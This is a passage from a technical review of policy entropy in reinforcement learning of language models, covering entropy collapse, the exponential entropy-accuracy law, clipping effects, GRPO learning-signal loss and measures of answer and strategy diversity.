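| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The table doesn't show how often each case occurs. The policy samples the 70% token seven times as often as the 10% token, so with equal advantages the likely token gets seven times as much total push. A rare token needs a much larger advantage than a common one before its effect on entropy outweighs the common token's.

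### Why the falls usually win

Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch. They treated each whole response as a single choice and compared its average log-probability with its advantage. The covariance was largest early on, when entropy was falling fastest, and stayed positive for the whole run. It was also higher on easy problems than on hard ones. They interpret this to mean that the policy starts out fairly well calibrated. It is more often right when it is more confident, so its likely responses tend to earn rewards.

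A tiny share of tokens accounts for much of the fall in entropy. At the first training step, the average covariance over all tokens was 0.003, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Two methods use this finding to slow the fall. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes in the probabilities of the highest-covariance tokens. Changing how they treated only 0.02% to 0.2% of tokens was enough to alter the whole entropy curve.

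The four cases also suggest that positive advantages cause most of the fall in entropy, because most tokens in a sampled response had high probability. Jin and colleagues tested this by training one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens with non-negative advantages and another only on tokens with non-positive ones. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats in the first and 0.884 nats in the second. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar pair of experiments.

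Researchers dispute whether the covariance formula predicts entropy changes step by step in a real run. Hao and colleagues compared its estimates with measured entropy changes for three models and found rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08. Their own formula, which also accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position, reached 0.61 to 0.72. Jin and colleagues also found weak correlations. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the theory assumes plain gradient steps, while AdamW, the usual choice for language models, rescales every step using past gradients.

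*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026; not the *DAPO* team) reports a far better result. In comparisons of saved checkpoints from 11 runs, the covariance formula gave the right direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, and its estimate of the size of the change was typically off by 13%.

These results are consistent if they test different halves of the argument. Yu and colleagues appear to have used the actual logit changes between checkpoints. That tests the first equation, which follows from the definition of entropy, up to an approximation. The failures concern the second half, which predicts the logit changes from advantages. The theory assumes that each context has independent logits, but in a real model all contexts share the same parameters, so an update aimed at one sentence shifts many others. The account therefore explains well why entropy tends to fall, but advantages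 alone can't be relied on to predict the next step of the entropy curve.

### The exponential law

Cui and colleagues found that one formula fitted the relationship between entropy and accuracy in all their runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

$R$ is accuracy on the validation problems, $H$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each run. When entropy reaches zero, $e^H$ is 1, so accuracy can't go above $b - a$. With $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.6 the ceiling is 0.4:

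| Policy entropy, in nats | $e^H$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.01 | 19.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 33.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 37.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 40.0% |

(Some online conversions of the paper drop the minus sign and print the ceiling as $a + b$, which would be 80% here.)

Each equal drop in entropy comes with a smaller gain in accuracy. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 nats adds 7.3 points, and going from 0.3 to 0.1 adds 4.9. Cui and colleagues describe this as a trade of uncertainty for accuracy, in which the policy stops improving when its entropy reaches zero.

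The evidence comes from training 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, on mathematics and programming. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came within the first 200 of 2,400 update steps. By step 800 both figures were above 90%, so the last two-thirds of training added little. The two constants $a$ and $b$ were enough to fit more than 200 data points per curve. Training Qwen2.5-7B with three different algorithms produced points on the same curve, which suggests that the constants depend more on the model and the training data than on the algorithm. Within the Qwen2.5 family both constants also changed smoothly with model size, so in principle runs on small models could predict the constants for a larger one.

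To test whether the law could forecast accuracy, they fitted its two constants to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The predictions of final accuracy were typically off by 0.5 points for mathematics and 1.9 points for programming.

The forecast is less impressive than it sounds. The first 36 steps were about 15% of the run. If the Qwen models followed the average pattern, they had already made more than three-quarters of their gains by then, and the forecast covered a stretch in which accuracy was nearly flat. Cui and colleagues don't compare it with a forecast that ignores entropy, such as a curve fitted to accuracy over time. The formula also needs a value for entropy at the later step. Near the end of such a run, almost any guess is close enough, because in the example above accuracy changes by only one point as entropy falls from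 0.05 nats to zero.

The good fit is also weak evidence that policy entropy is traded for accuracy, because two curves with matching shapes will fit a simple formula whether or not one causes the other.

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) gives some theoretical support for the exponential form. It derives an approximate version of the law, but only for a particular learning-rate schedule and a fully trained policy that always earns the maximum reward. The derivation also uses the entropy over whole responses, while training software logs an average over tokens.

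Cui and colleagues note that other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other starting models or with off-policy data, and they call the predictability "not arguably universal". They also fitted the law only to runs without an entropy bonus or a penalty for drifting from the original model. When they did intervene, they saw no relationship between the level of entropy and performance.

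The law did not hold under KL-Cov, an intervention from the same paper. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as in the ordinary run after that run had levelled off. The formula predicts lower accuracy at higher entropy, but average accuracy over seven mathematics tests was 40.6% with KL-Cov and 38.6% without it for Qwen2.5-7B, and 52.2% and 45.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The ceiling $b - a$ therefore applies to a model trained with a particular recipe, and a different recipe can exceed it.

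High entropy did not guarantee better results. A plain entropy bonus did almost nothing when small and made entropy explode when large. At the one setting that kept entropy steady, accuracy was no better than in the other runs. A penalty for drifting from the original model also kept entropy steady, but accuracy got worse.

### Raising accuracy while entropy stays put

To test directly whether the policy trades entropy for accuracy, Jin and colleagues tried to keep its entropy from falling below its starting level. They measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 training problems before training and used the result, 0.366 nats, as the target. During training, they added an entropy bonus whenever entropy was below the target. The bonus grew slightly with each step below the target and shrank with each step above it.

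Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising anyway, from 10.0% before training to 34.0%. In the ordinary run, entropy collapsed to 0.018 nats and accuracy levelled off at 31.4%.

By a rough calculation, the controlled run ended with accuracy 20 points higher than the law predicts. A curve of the form $b - a\,e^H$ through the start and end of the ordinary run has $a$ = 0.51 and $b$ = 0.83. At the controlled run's final entropy of 0.309 nats, that curve gives an accuracy of 14%.

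Jin and colleagues also changed entropy without a bonus, by moving the clipping thresholds. Clipping mostly affects rare tokens. Loosening the upper threshold lets rare tokens with positive advantages become more likely, which raises entropy. Loosening the lower threshold lets those with negative advantages become even rarer, which speeds up entropy collapse.

The table shows the final entropy and accuracy for several versions of the same run, all with four updates per batch. Accuracy is averaged over five mathematics tests.

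| Version | Final entropy | AIME 2024 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clipping, 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.018 | 31.4% | 45.0% |
| Upper threshold raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 33.3% | 44.0% |
| Lower threshold loosened to 0.72 | 0.016 | 27.8% | 43.9% |
| Lower threshold tightened to 0.88 | 0.047 | 32.2% | 42.2% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 34.4% | 45.0% |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 34.0% | 45.4% |
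| Non-positive advantages only | 0.884 | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Non-negative advantages only | 0.015 | 27.6% | 42.3% |

Final entropy differs by a factor of 60 between the lowest and highest rows, while average accuracy stays within about three points. Raising the upper clipping threshold by 0.08 turned an entropy collapse into a rise above the starting level. More updates per batch amplified the rise or fall that the clipping produced.

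KL-Cov and Clip-Cov also performed worse here than in Cui and colleagues' experiments. Both kept entropy at about 0.2 nats, but average accuracy was 43.5% for KL-Cov and 45.0% for Clip-Cov, no better than ordinary training. The base model and tests were different, so these results don't contradict the earlier gains, but they make those gains look less general.

### Comparing finished runs

Entropy might still help a developer choose between runs, even if it can't show how accurate each one is. Jin and colleagues calculated rank correlations between entropy and performance on seven tests. A correlation of +1 would mean that runs with more entropy always did better, and −1 that they always did worse.

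| Test | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

The final entropies and scores of the 29 trained models reproduce the table's coefficients, so these correlations compare finished models rather than steps within a run. If the exponential law applied across runs with the same starting model, every coefficient in the middle column would be close to −1. Only the coefficient for LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, comes near that, although the models were trained only on mathematics. On IF-Eval the correlation was positive.

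Some of the correlations may be weak because most runs finished within a few points of one another on the mathematics tests, and noise can easily change the ranking of scores that close. The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint on the 2025 AIME, whereas the entropy comes from the last training step. Neither problem would explain why two tests gave strong correlations with opposite signs.

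The signs of the correlations also depend on the model. When Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation on IF-Eval was −0.83 instead of +0.63. That figure comes from only six models, so its exact size means little, but it rules out any simple rule such as "more entropy means better instruction following".

The right-hand column is more consistent. On all five mathematics tests, models with higher entropy tended to solve more problems within 64 attempts, though the correlations were moderate at best. This makes sense because a policy that gives nearly the same response every time gains little from extra attempts.

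Yu and colleagues compared six training algorithms on two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and also found no stable ordering. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger one. KL-Cov had the best average of the six on the larger model and the second-worst on the smaller. Each algorithm was run only once on each model, and some of the tests had 40 problems or fewer, so small differences between algorithms mean little. GTPO's respectable accuracy at very low entropy is harder to attribute to noise.

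### Confidence in wrong answers

Low entropy means that the policy is confident, which is useful only if confidence goes with being right. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to its correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses generally had higher probabilities. After GRPO training, the model was right more often, but both kinds of response had become more probable and the gap between them had narrowed. Its confidence had therefore become a poorer guide to whether a response was correct.

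Overconfidence increased as entropy fell. It was highest with a negative entropy bonus, which deliberately speeds up the collapse, followed by ordinary training, a small positive bonus, and a larger positive bonus. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also became more confident after training, and the gap in confidence between its right and wrong answers shrank.

This fits the covariance that Cui and colleagues measured, which was high at the start and lower later. If a response's probability becomes a weaker predictor of its correctness, likely responses have less of an advantage over unlikely ones, and entropy falls more slowly. A fall in entropy late in a run is then also weaker evidence of learning than the same fall early on, because the policy may only be becoming more confident in answers it already gave, including wrong ones.

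### What the law can still claim

The law still describes ordinary runs with symmetric clipping and no entropy bonus well. When entropy is close to zero in such a run, most of the improvement has probably already happened. In Jin and colleagues' ordinary run, entropy also collapsed early and accuracy plateaued.

Lowering entropy doesn't necessarily raise accuracy. In one comparison, the run with the lowest entropy, which was trained only on non-negative advantages, had one of the lowest average accuracies. Developers also can't apply the law to recipes that raise the upper clipping threshold, as *DAPO* and many later recipes do, because that change alone can make entropy rise.

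Part of the link between entropy and accuracy may come from simple averaging. Yu and colleagues split policy entropy into two parts:

$$H = p\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of correct responses, and the other two terms are the average token entropies of correct and wrong responses. Entropy is averaged within each response, not pooled over all tokens. In all 12 trained models, wrong responses had higher entropy than correct ones. This was also true among responses to the same questions, although for the two GTPO models the difference was within the margin of error.

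Suppose policy entropy averages 0.2 nats on correct responses and 0.5 on wrong ones. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70% and those averages stay the same, overall entropy falls from 0.41 to 0.29 nats because the policy produces fewer wrong responses. In this example, the improvement in accuracy causes the fall in entropy, whereas the idea of a trade assumes that entropy is given up to gain accuracy.

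Training software could log the two parts separately with almost no extra computation, since it already has the entropy and reward of every response. Researchers could then distinguish a fall in $H_{\text{correct}}$ from a fall in the number of wrong answers.

### Variety among tokens, answers and plans

Logged entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. People watch it largely because they take it as a measure of exploration, meaning how many different things the policy tries, but a policy can vary its wording and still always reach the same answer.

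Two extreme cases show how loosely token entropy is connected to the variety of a policy's answers. A policy that picks at random between "so" and "thus" at hundreds of points in a solution, but always answers 7, has high token entropy and no variety in its answers. Another policy might choose between two methods with equal probability at the start of a 1,000-token response and be certain of every token after that. Its average token entropy is only 0.0007 nats, but if the methods give different answers, the entropy of its answers is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers.

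Real models show a milder version of the first case. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared several trained models with the models they started from. They sampled 32 responses to each mathematics question and calculated both the token entropy and the entropy of the final answers. In two of the comparisons the measures moved in opposite directions:

| Trained model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
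|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL (1.5 billion parameters) | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

An answer entropy of 1.61 nats corresponds to five equally common answers, and 0.61 to slightly fewer than two. The models had become less certain of their next token but much more consistent in their answers. Both measures fell in two other families, AceReason and Skywork. However, Skywork's 7B model had lower token entropy than AceReason's (0.16 against 0.23) but slightly higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

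Answer entropy fell in every comparison while accuracy rose, so it looks like the better tracker of the two. This is partly because, when a question has one right answer, a policy that gets it right more often must end up with less varied answers. Answer entropy also falls when a policy settles on the same wrong answer, so it can't replace a grader. Measuring it adds little work to a GRPO run, which already samples several responses per problem and has a grader extract their answers.

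Higher token entropy didn't stop the range of problems a model could solve from shrinking. Given many attempts, the ProRL model solved 36 questions that its starting model had missed, but failed on 163 that the starting model had solved. Wu and colleagues conclude that token-level uncertainty is an incomplete measure of exploration.

Entropy can also measure how varied a policy's plans are. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated planning tokens, which steer a solution, from execution tokens, which carry it out. To find the planning tokens, they collected phrases of three to five words, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Typical examples are "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that". They counted all tokens outside these phrases as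 execution. They then measured how often the policy used each planning phrase and calculated the entropy of that distribution, which they call semantic entropy.

In the Qwen models, token entropy fell while semantic entropy rose steadily, along with accuracy and response length. In Llama, semantic entropy began to rise later in the run. In MiMO-VL, a model that also handles images, token entropy collapsed while semantic entropy stayed high.

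Their explanation is that execution tokens far outnumber planning tokens and so dominate the average. For example, a 1,000-token response with 50 planning tokens at 1.0 nats each and 950 execution tokens at 0.3 has an average entropy of 0.335. If the planning tokens rise to 1.5 and the execution tokens fall to 0.1, the average drops to 0.17. Logged entropy would roughly halve even though the policy had become less certain about the choices that matter most for exploration.

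An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports part of this. When they added a uniform entropy bonus to the training of Qwen2.5-7B, token entropy rose and responses grew much longer, but accuracy on MATH-500 was 57.4%, compared with 77.6% without the bonus. When they instead gave planning tokens extra weight in the update, semantic entropy rose and accuracy reached 80.2%. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, so high entropy is a poor way to identify them. Many of the other high-entropy tokens involved variations in phrasing.

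*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found a different pattern when it trained Qwen3-14B with *DAPO* and measured the change in entropy token by token. Tokens with low entropy barely changed, and the largest changes were increases among tokens that already had high entropy. *DAPO*'s raised clipping threshold may explain some of the difference, since it favours increases. Which tokens drive the change in average entropy probably depends on the training recipe.

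Semantic entropy also has a weakness. It counts phrases, so a policy that writes longer responses with more remarks like "let's check this another way" can score higher without finding more ways to solve any particular problem. In a related approach, *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates differences in surface wording from differences in content at single token positions.

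Yu and colleagues measured strategies more directly. They grouped the correct solutions to each problem by their core method, had people check the grouping, and calculated an effective number of strategies. This number is 2 if a policy uses two methods equally often, and about 1.4 if it uses one of them 90% of the time. It fell in every trained model for which they could report it, to between 83.7% and 99.9% of its original value. Cheng and colleagues also found fewer strategies per question after training. So after training, the policy may use a wider range of planning phrases overall but fewer methods for each problem.

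Trained models that kept more strategies tended to do better over many attempts, as measured by pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 for the smaller model size and 1.00 for the larger. Yu and colleagues treat this as exploratory because it rests on only six smaller models and five larger ones. GTPO kept the fewest strategies at both sizes and had the lowest pass@64 on MATH-500, at 85.6% and 89.6%, compared with 92.8% and 94.8% before training. The number of strategies kept had little to do with accuracy on a single attempt, where the algorithm that kept the most never had the highest average.

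## Low entropy as a warning that learning will stall

Policy entropy does not reliably indicate a model's accuracy, but it might still predict how much the model can improve. A policy with very low entropy writes nearly the same response each time, so its rollouts for a prompt tend to all succeed or all fail. In GRPO, a group of rollouts with equal rewards provides no learning signal. If runs stall this way, a developer might be able to predict the stall from the entropy curve, or even from the model's entropy before reinforcement learning starts.

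### When most groups teach nothing

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, and the software samples $g$ rollouts. All of them succeed with probability $p^g$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^g$. The chance that the group teaches the policy nothing is therefore

$$p^g + (1-p)^g$$

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) defines a threshold $p^*(g)$, the accuracy below which the chance that $g$ sampled answers are all correct or all wrong exceeds one half. When accuracy $p$ is low, the chance that all $g$ are correct, $p^g$, is negligible, so the threshold is close to $1 - 2^{-1/g}$.

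| Rollouts per prompt | Threshold accuracy | Groups with identical rewards at 2% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% | 92% |
| 8 | 8.3% | 85% |
| 16 | 4.2% | 72% |
| 32 | 2.1% | 52% |
| 64 | 1.1% | 27% |

Doubling the number of rollouts roughly halves the threshold. At 2% accuracy, 64 rollouts would give a mix of correct and incorrect answers for 73% of prompts, though generating them would take eight times as much compute as generating eight. Aphale and Liu's conclusion that more rollouts don't help a collapsed policy is therefore too strong.

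The formula is symmetric, so with eight rollouts most groups also have identical rewards above 91.7% accuracy, when the problems have become too easy for the policy. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of 800 logged groups of four rollouts had identical rewards when Qwen3.5-9B trained on GSM8K. If all the problems were equally hard, this rate would fit an accuracy of either 9% or 91%.

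The variance of the rewards within a group measures the same loss of signal. If a group's mean reward is $\bar r$, its variance is $\bar r(1-\bar r)$. The average of $\bar r$ is $p$, and the average of $\bar r^2$ is $p^2 + p(1-p)/g$, so the expected variance is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

With eight rollouts, the expected reward variance within a group is 0.219 at 50% accuracy, 0.067 at the threshold and 0.017 at 2%. GRPO partly offsets low variance by dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a group of $g$ rollouts, $k$ of them correct, contributes an update scaled by $\sqrt{k(g-k)}/g$. This scale is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.50 for an even split, so any group of eight that mixes correct and incorrect rollouts gives at least 66% of the maximum. The share of groups that are mixed therefore matters most. *DRIFT*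 (2026) sets a minimum of 80% mixed groups, which for groups of eight requires an accuracy between about 18% and 82%.

These thresholds are optimistic because they assume that every problem is equally hard. If the policy has an 18.7% chance of solving each problem, 19% of groups of eight have identical rewards. If it instead has a 1% chance on half the problems and a 36.4% chance on the rest, its average accuracy is the same, but 47% of groups have identical rewards. A developer can avoid the assumption by counting these groups directly, since the software already has every reward.

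### Longer supervised training, worse reinforcement learning

Aphale and Liu looked for runs that stall because of the model they start from. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-3B supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example answers) on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions, and saved five checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs (passes through the data). They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps on about 1,100 other problems, using eight rollouts per problem and rewarding only programs that passed every test. They did all this with three random seeds, for 15 runs in total.

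The test set was 40 problems from HumanEval+, a collection of short programming exercises. The "peak" column below gives the best score from evaluations run every 50 steps with 20 samples per problem. The last two columns come from a more precise evaluation with 128 samples per problem.

| Epochs of SFT | Entropy before RL, in nats | pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | pass@10 before RL | pass@10 after RL |
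|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

More supervised training raised accuracy before reinforcement learning but lowered the peak accuracy reached during it. Developers commonly start reinforcement learning from the most accurate checkpoint, which here would have been the worst choice. The five checkpoints differed little in how many problems they could solve within 64 attempts, ranging from 90% to 93%.

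Aphale and Liu calculated the rank correlations of entropy and accuracy with peak pass@10 across the 15 runs, after subtracting each seed's average. The correlation was +0.69 for entropy before reinforcement learning and −0.75 for accuracy. It was strongest for entropy at step 10, at +0.82, and was +0.75 for entropy at step 150.

These correlations are weaker evidence for entropy as a warning sign than they look, because nearly everything in the experiment changes with the length of supervised training. That length alone perfectly predicts the ranking of the five average peaks, but entropy does not, since the checkpoint with 3.8 epochs had the second-highest entropy and the second-worst peak.

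The effect is also smaller in the more precise evaluation. The gap between the first and last checkpoints is 32.5 points at the peak but 4.4 points in the last column, and reinforcement learning lowered pass@10 for all five checkpoints. Taking the best of eight noisy evaluations inflates the peaks a little, but it can't account for most of the difference. In the seed that Aphale and Liu describe in detail, the run from the first checkpoint stayed within 5% of its peak until the end.

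A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, showed no inversion. Its accuracy was 35.1% after 1.0 epoch and 41.3% after 5.8, more than four times the threshold. Its entropy fell from 0.399 to 0.185 nats, but peak pass@10 stayed between 86.1% and 89.1%, and every checkpoint improved slightly on the precise evaluation. Low entropy may therefore be dangerous only when accuracy is low, but this comparison can't establish that because it covers only two models, which also differ in size and family.

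### Gaps in the explanation

Aphale and Liu describe a cycle in which low entropy makes rollouts alike, so they earn identical rewards, which remove the learning signal, and the policy deteriorates further. In the run from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, accuracy fell to 8.5% by step 50 and 2.0% by step 200. At 2.0% accuracy, the formula implies that all rollouts receive the same reward in 85% of groups.

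The threshold explains why a policy with 2% accuracy learns slowly, but not why its accuracy fell that low. Accuracy dropped from 18.7% to 8.5% while it was still above the threshold, when most groups should have been mixed. A lack of signal should also leave a policy unchanged rather than make it worse. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the model's parameters) caused the later decline. The policy wasn't completely stuck, as its pass@10 recovered from 17.6% at step 200 to 33.1% at step 400.

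Before training, the variance formula is also a misleading predictor of the eventual peak. It assigns the strongest signal to the most accurate checkpoint, so its correlation with the peak is −0.75, the same as for accuracy.

Aphale and Liu tried to repair the longest supervised training by repeating it with label smoothing, which teaches the model to give every token in the vocabulary a little probability. This produced the highest entropy in the study and an accuracy of 60.0%, at which about 98% of groups of eight should contain both right and wrong answers. But peak pass@10 was 21.4%, the lowest of any run. Aphale and Liu think this happened because smoothing spreads probability over irrelevant tokens instead of plausible alternatives. High entropy of that kind doesn't help learning, but with so many mixed groups, identical rewards can't have caused this run's rapid loss of ability. A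 penalty for drifting from the original model also lowered peak pass@10, from 82.4% to 68.4% for the first checkpoint and from 52.7% to 46.1% for the last. Each repair used one seed and one setting.

### The two-stage check

Aphale and Liu turned their results into a check with two stages. The first flags a checkpoint as risky if its entropy before reinforcement learning is below 0.18 nats. The second flags a run if entropy falls by more than 50% between steps 10 and 150. Stopping at step 150 would save 62.5% of a 400-step run. These are the results for the seed they used to choose the cut-offs, with peaks averaged over all three seeds:

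| Epochs of SFT | Entropy before RL, in nats | Fall by step 150 | Flagged by | Peak pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | Neither stage | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | First stage | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | Both stages | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | Neither stage | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | Both stages | 48.1% |

The check flags the worst checkpoint but misses the second worst. Aphale and Liu treat the high entropy at 3.8 epochs as a quirk of this seed and say the second stage guards against such readings, but the second stage missed it too. The first stage also flags the 1.9-epoch checkpoint they recommend using, which did best on the precise evaluation.

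On DeepSeek-Coder, every checkpoint's average entropy was above 0.18 nats, so the first stage correctly raised no alarm. But the 5.8-epoch checkpoint averaged only 0.185, and the spread across seeds implies that at least one seed was below the cut-off. Aphale and Liu claim only that lower entropy signals higher risk, and they don't expect the 0.18 cut-off to carry over to other models.

A developer also cannot compare 0.18 with the entropy in an ordinary training log, because Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the first position of the response. Before training, they averaged it over 40 problems. During training, they took the lowest value among five problems, so a single problem could trigger the second stage.

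### Other tests of starting entropy

Other experiments support the warning about accuracy more clearly than they support the use of entropy. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that a later supervised checkpoint of a 30-billion-parameter model had higher pass@1 than an earlier one but failed under reinforcement learning. The researchers chose their starting point by pass@k and response length instead.

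*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised training designed to keep entropy high. The model was trained on correct solutions to which it gave low probability, and the full version also reduced the probability of wrong solutions that the model had rated as likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started reinforcement learning with higher entropy after the full version than after ordinary supervised training. With the full version, average accuracy on six mathematics tests then rose by 4.3 points to 41.3%, compared with 2.1 points to 37.8% with ordinary training. But the opposite approach, training on the most predictable solutions, was followed by a gain of 3.1 points, which also exceeded that of ordinary training. During reinforcement learning, the full version's pass@k also went from 2.5 points above ordinary training's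 to 1.3 points below.

*Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (Shen, 2026; a different Shen from the chess study) provides the clearest counterexample, using geometry problems with images. Shen prepared the same model for reinforcement learning in three ways. Early in reinforcement learning, one version had an entropy of 0.10 to 0.16 nats, and the other two had 0.015 to 0.04. All three reached a best validation accuracy between 53.1% and 53.8%. The high-entropy version led by 2.0 to 5.2 points on pass@16 before reinforcement learning, but the final scores of all three were within 1.1 points. Shen didn't repeat the training with different seeds, and the three versions learned from different sets of problems, but very low entropy didn't hold two of the runs back relative to the third.

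Entropy measured at the start of training can also fail to predict differences that develop later. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares agents whose supervised training covered only their own actions with agents that also learned to predict the environment's replies. Two runs with four-billion-parameter models began with similar reward and entropy, but the agent that had learned to predict replies finished with higher reward, and its entropy was still rising late in training. With eight-billion-parameter models, entropy again diverged, but training reward converged.

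The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an alternative to entropy for forecasting reward gains, based on a few dozen groups of rollouts scored before reinforcement learning. The method multiplies how often a behaviour occurs by the average advantage of the rollouts that show it, and by a constant fitted on a single completed run. Predicted and actual reward gains had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs.

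### The whole path of entropy

Entropy at the end of a run may matter less than entropy along the way. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that runs with low entropy throughout performed worse, while runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps performed about the same. This makes sense if entropy helps by letting the policy try different solutions, because high entropy at the end can't make up for solutions the policy didn't try earlier.

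The researchers, mostly at Apple, trained two Qwen3 models on AppWorld, in which an agent completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. They used 90 training tasks and 168 ordinary test tasks. The table gives the average share of test tasks completed over three runs, and the change in entropy from the start of training to the best checkpoint.

| Algorithm | 8B: change in entropy | 8B: score | 32B: change in entropy | 32B: score |
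|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −64% | 46% | −57% | 67% |
| LOOP | −53% | 40% | −60% | 66% |
| REPO-R | −9% | 49% | +7% | 73% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | −6% | 48% | +27% | 71% |
| ADAPO | −2% | 53% | +102% | 78% |
| GSPO | +2% | 56% | −14% | 69% |
| RLOO | +4% | 53% | −36% | 77% |
| DAPO | +40% | 51% | +298% | 73% |

LOOP is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and GSPO clips whole responses instead of tokens. RLOO makes only one update per batch, so it stays on-policy. REPO-R and ADAPO are Petrenko and colleagues' own methods, which push entropy back towards its starting level by adjusting the advantages or the upper clipping threshold.

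For both models, the two algorithms that lost the most entropy had the lowest scores. Across all eight algorithms, the rank correlation between change in entropy and score is about 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger. But more entropy didn't always mean a higher score. DAPO roughly quadrupled the larger model's entropy and only matched REPO-R, while RLOO lost about a third and came within a point of the best score.

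The table compares start and end points, so it can't show that the path matters more. To show that, Petrenko and colleagues added up the entropy at every step before each checkpoint and found that this total rose with test accuracy. Within one run, some of that relationship is automatic because the total can only grow as training continues. Comparing the totals of different runs at the same step would be a fairer test.

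The relationship was weaker in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller model scored 45% after GRPO cut its entropy by 47%, and 43% after DAPO raised it by 158%. DAPO raised the larger model's entropy about sixfold and produced the lowest score of the five algorithms tested, at 43%. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's developers had already optimised it heavily for such problems, so further training mostly strengthened solutions it could already produce, whereas AppWorld required it to find new ones. This might also explain why Jin and colleagues found little connection between entropy and accuracy in their mathematics runs.

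Petrenko and colleagues came closest to testing whether low entropy predicts that learning will stall. They trained the smaller model on one task and then on the other, in both orders, with three seeds. Models whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO learned the second task much worse than models trained with DAPO or REPO-R. However, each model appears to have been trained with the same algorithm in both stages, and GRPO was already weaker on AppWorld when training started from the original model. Using one algorithm for all the models in the second stage would separate the effect of low entropy from the effect of GRPO.

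Rounding in the training software can also make entropy collapse. Some software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before computing the probability ratio used for clipping. The rounding errors are symmetric, but exponentiation turns them into a slight upward bias in the ratio. Tokens then reach the upper clipping threshold too early and the lower one too late, which favours a fall in entropy. The rounding changed the clipping decision for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. When Petrenko and colleagues removed the rounding and also switched to a more precise 16-bit format for training, entropy in a *DAPO* run on AppWorld rose instead of collapsing. A sudden fall in entropy may therefore be a reason to check the software before drawing conclusions about the model.

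### Rewarding the model for confidence

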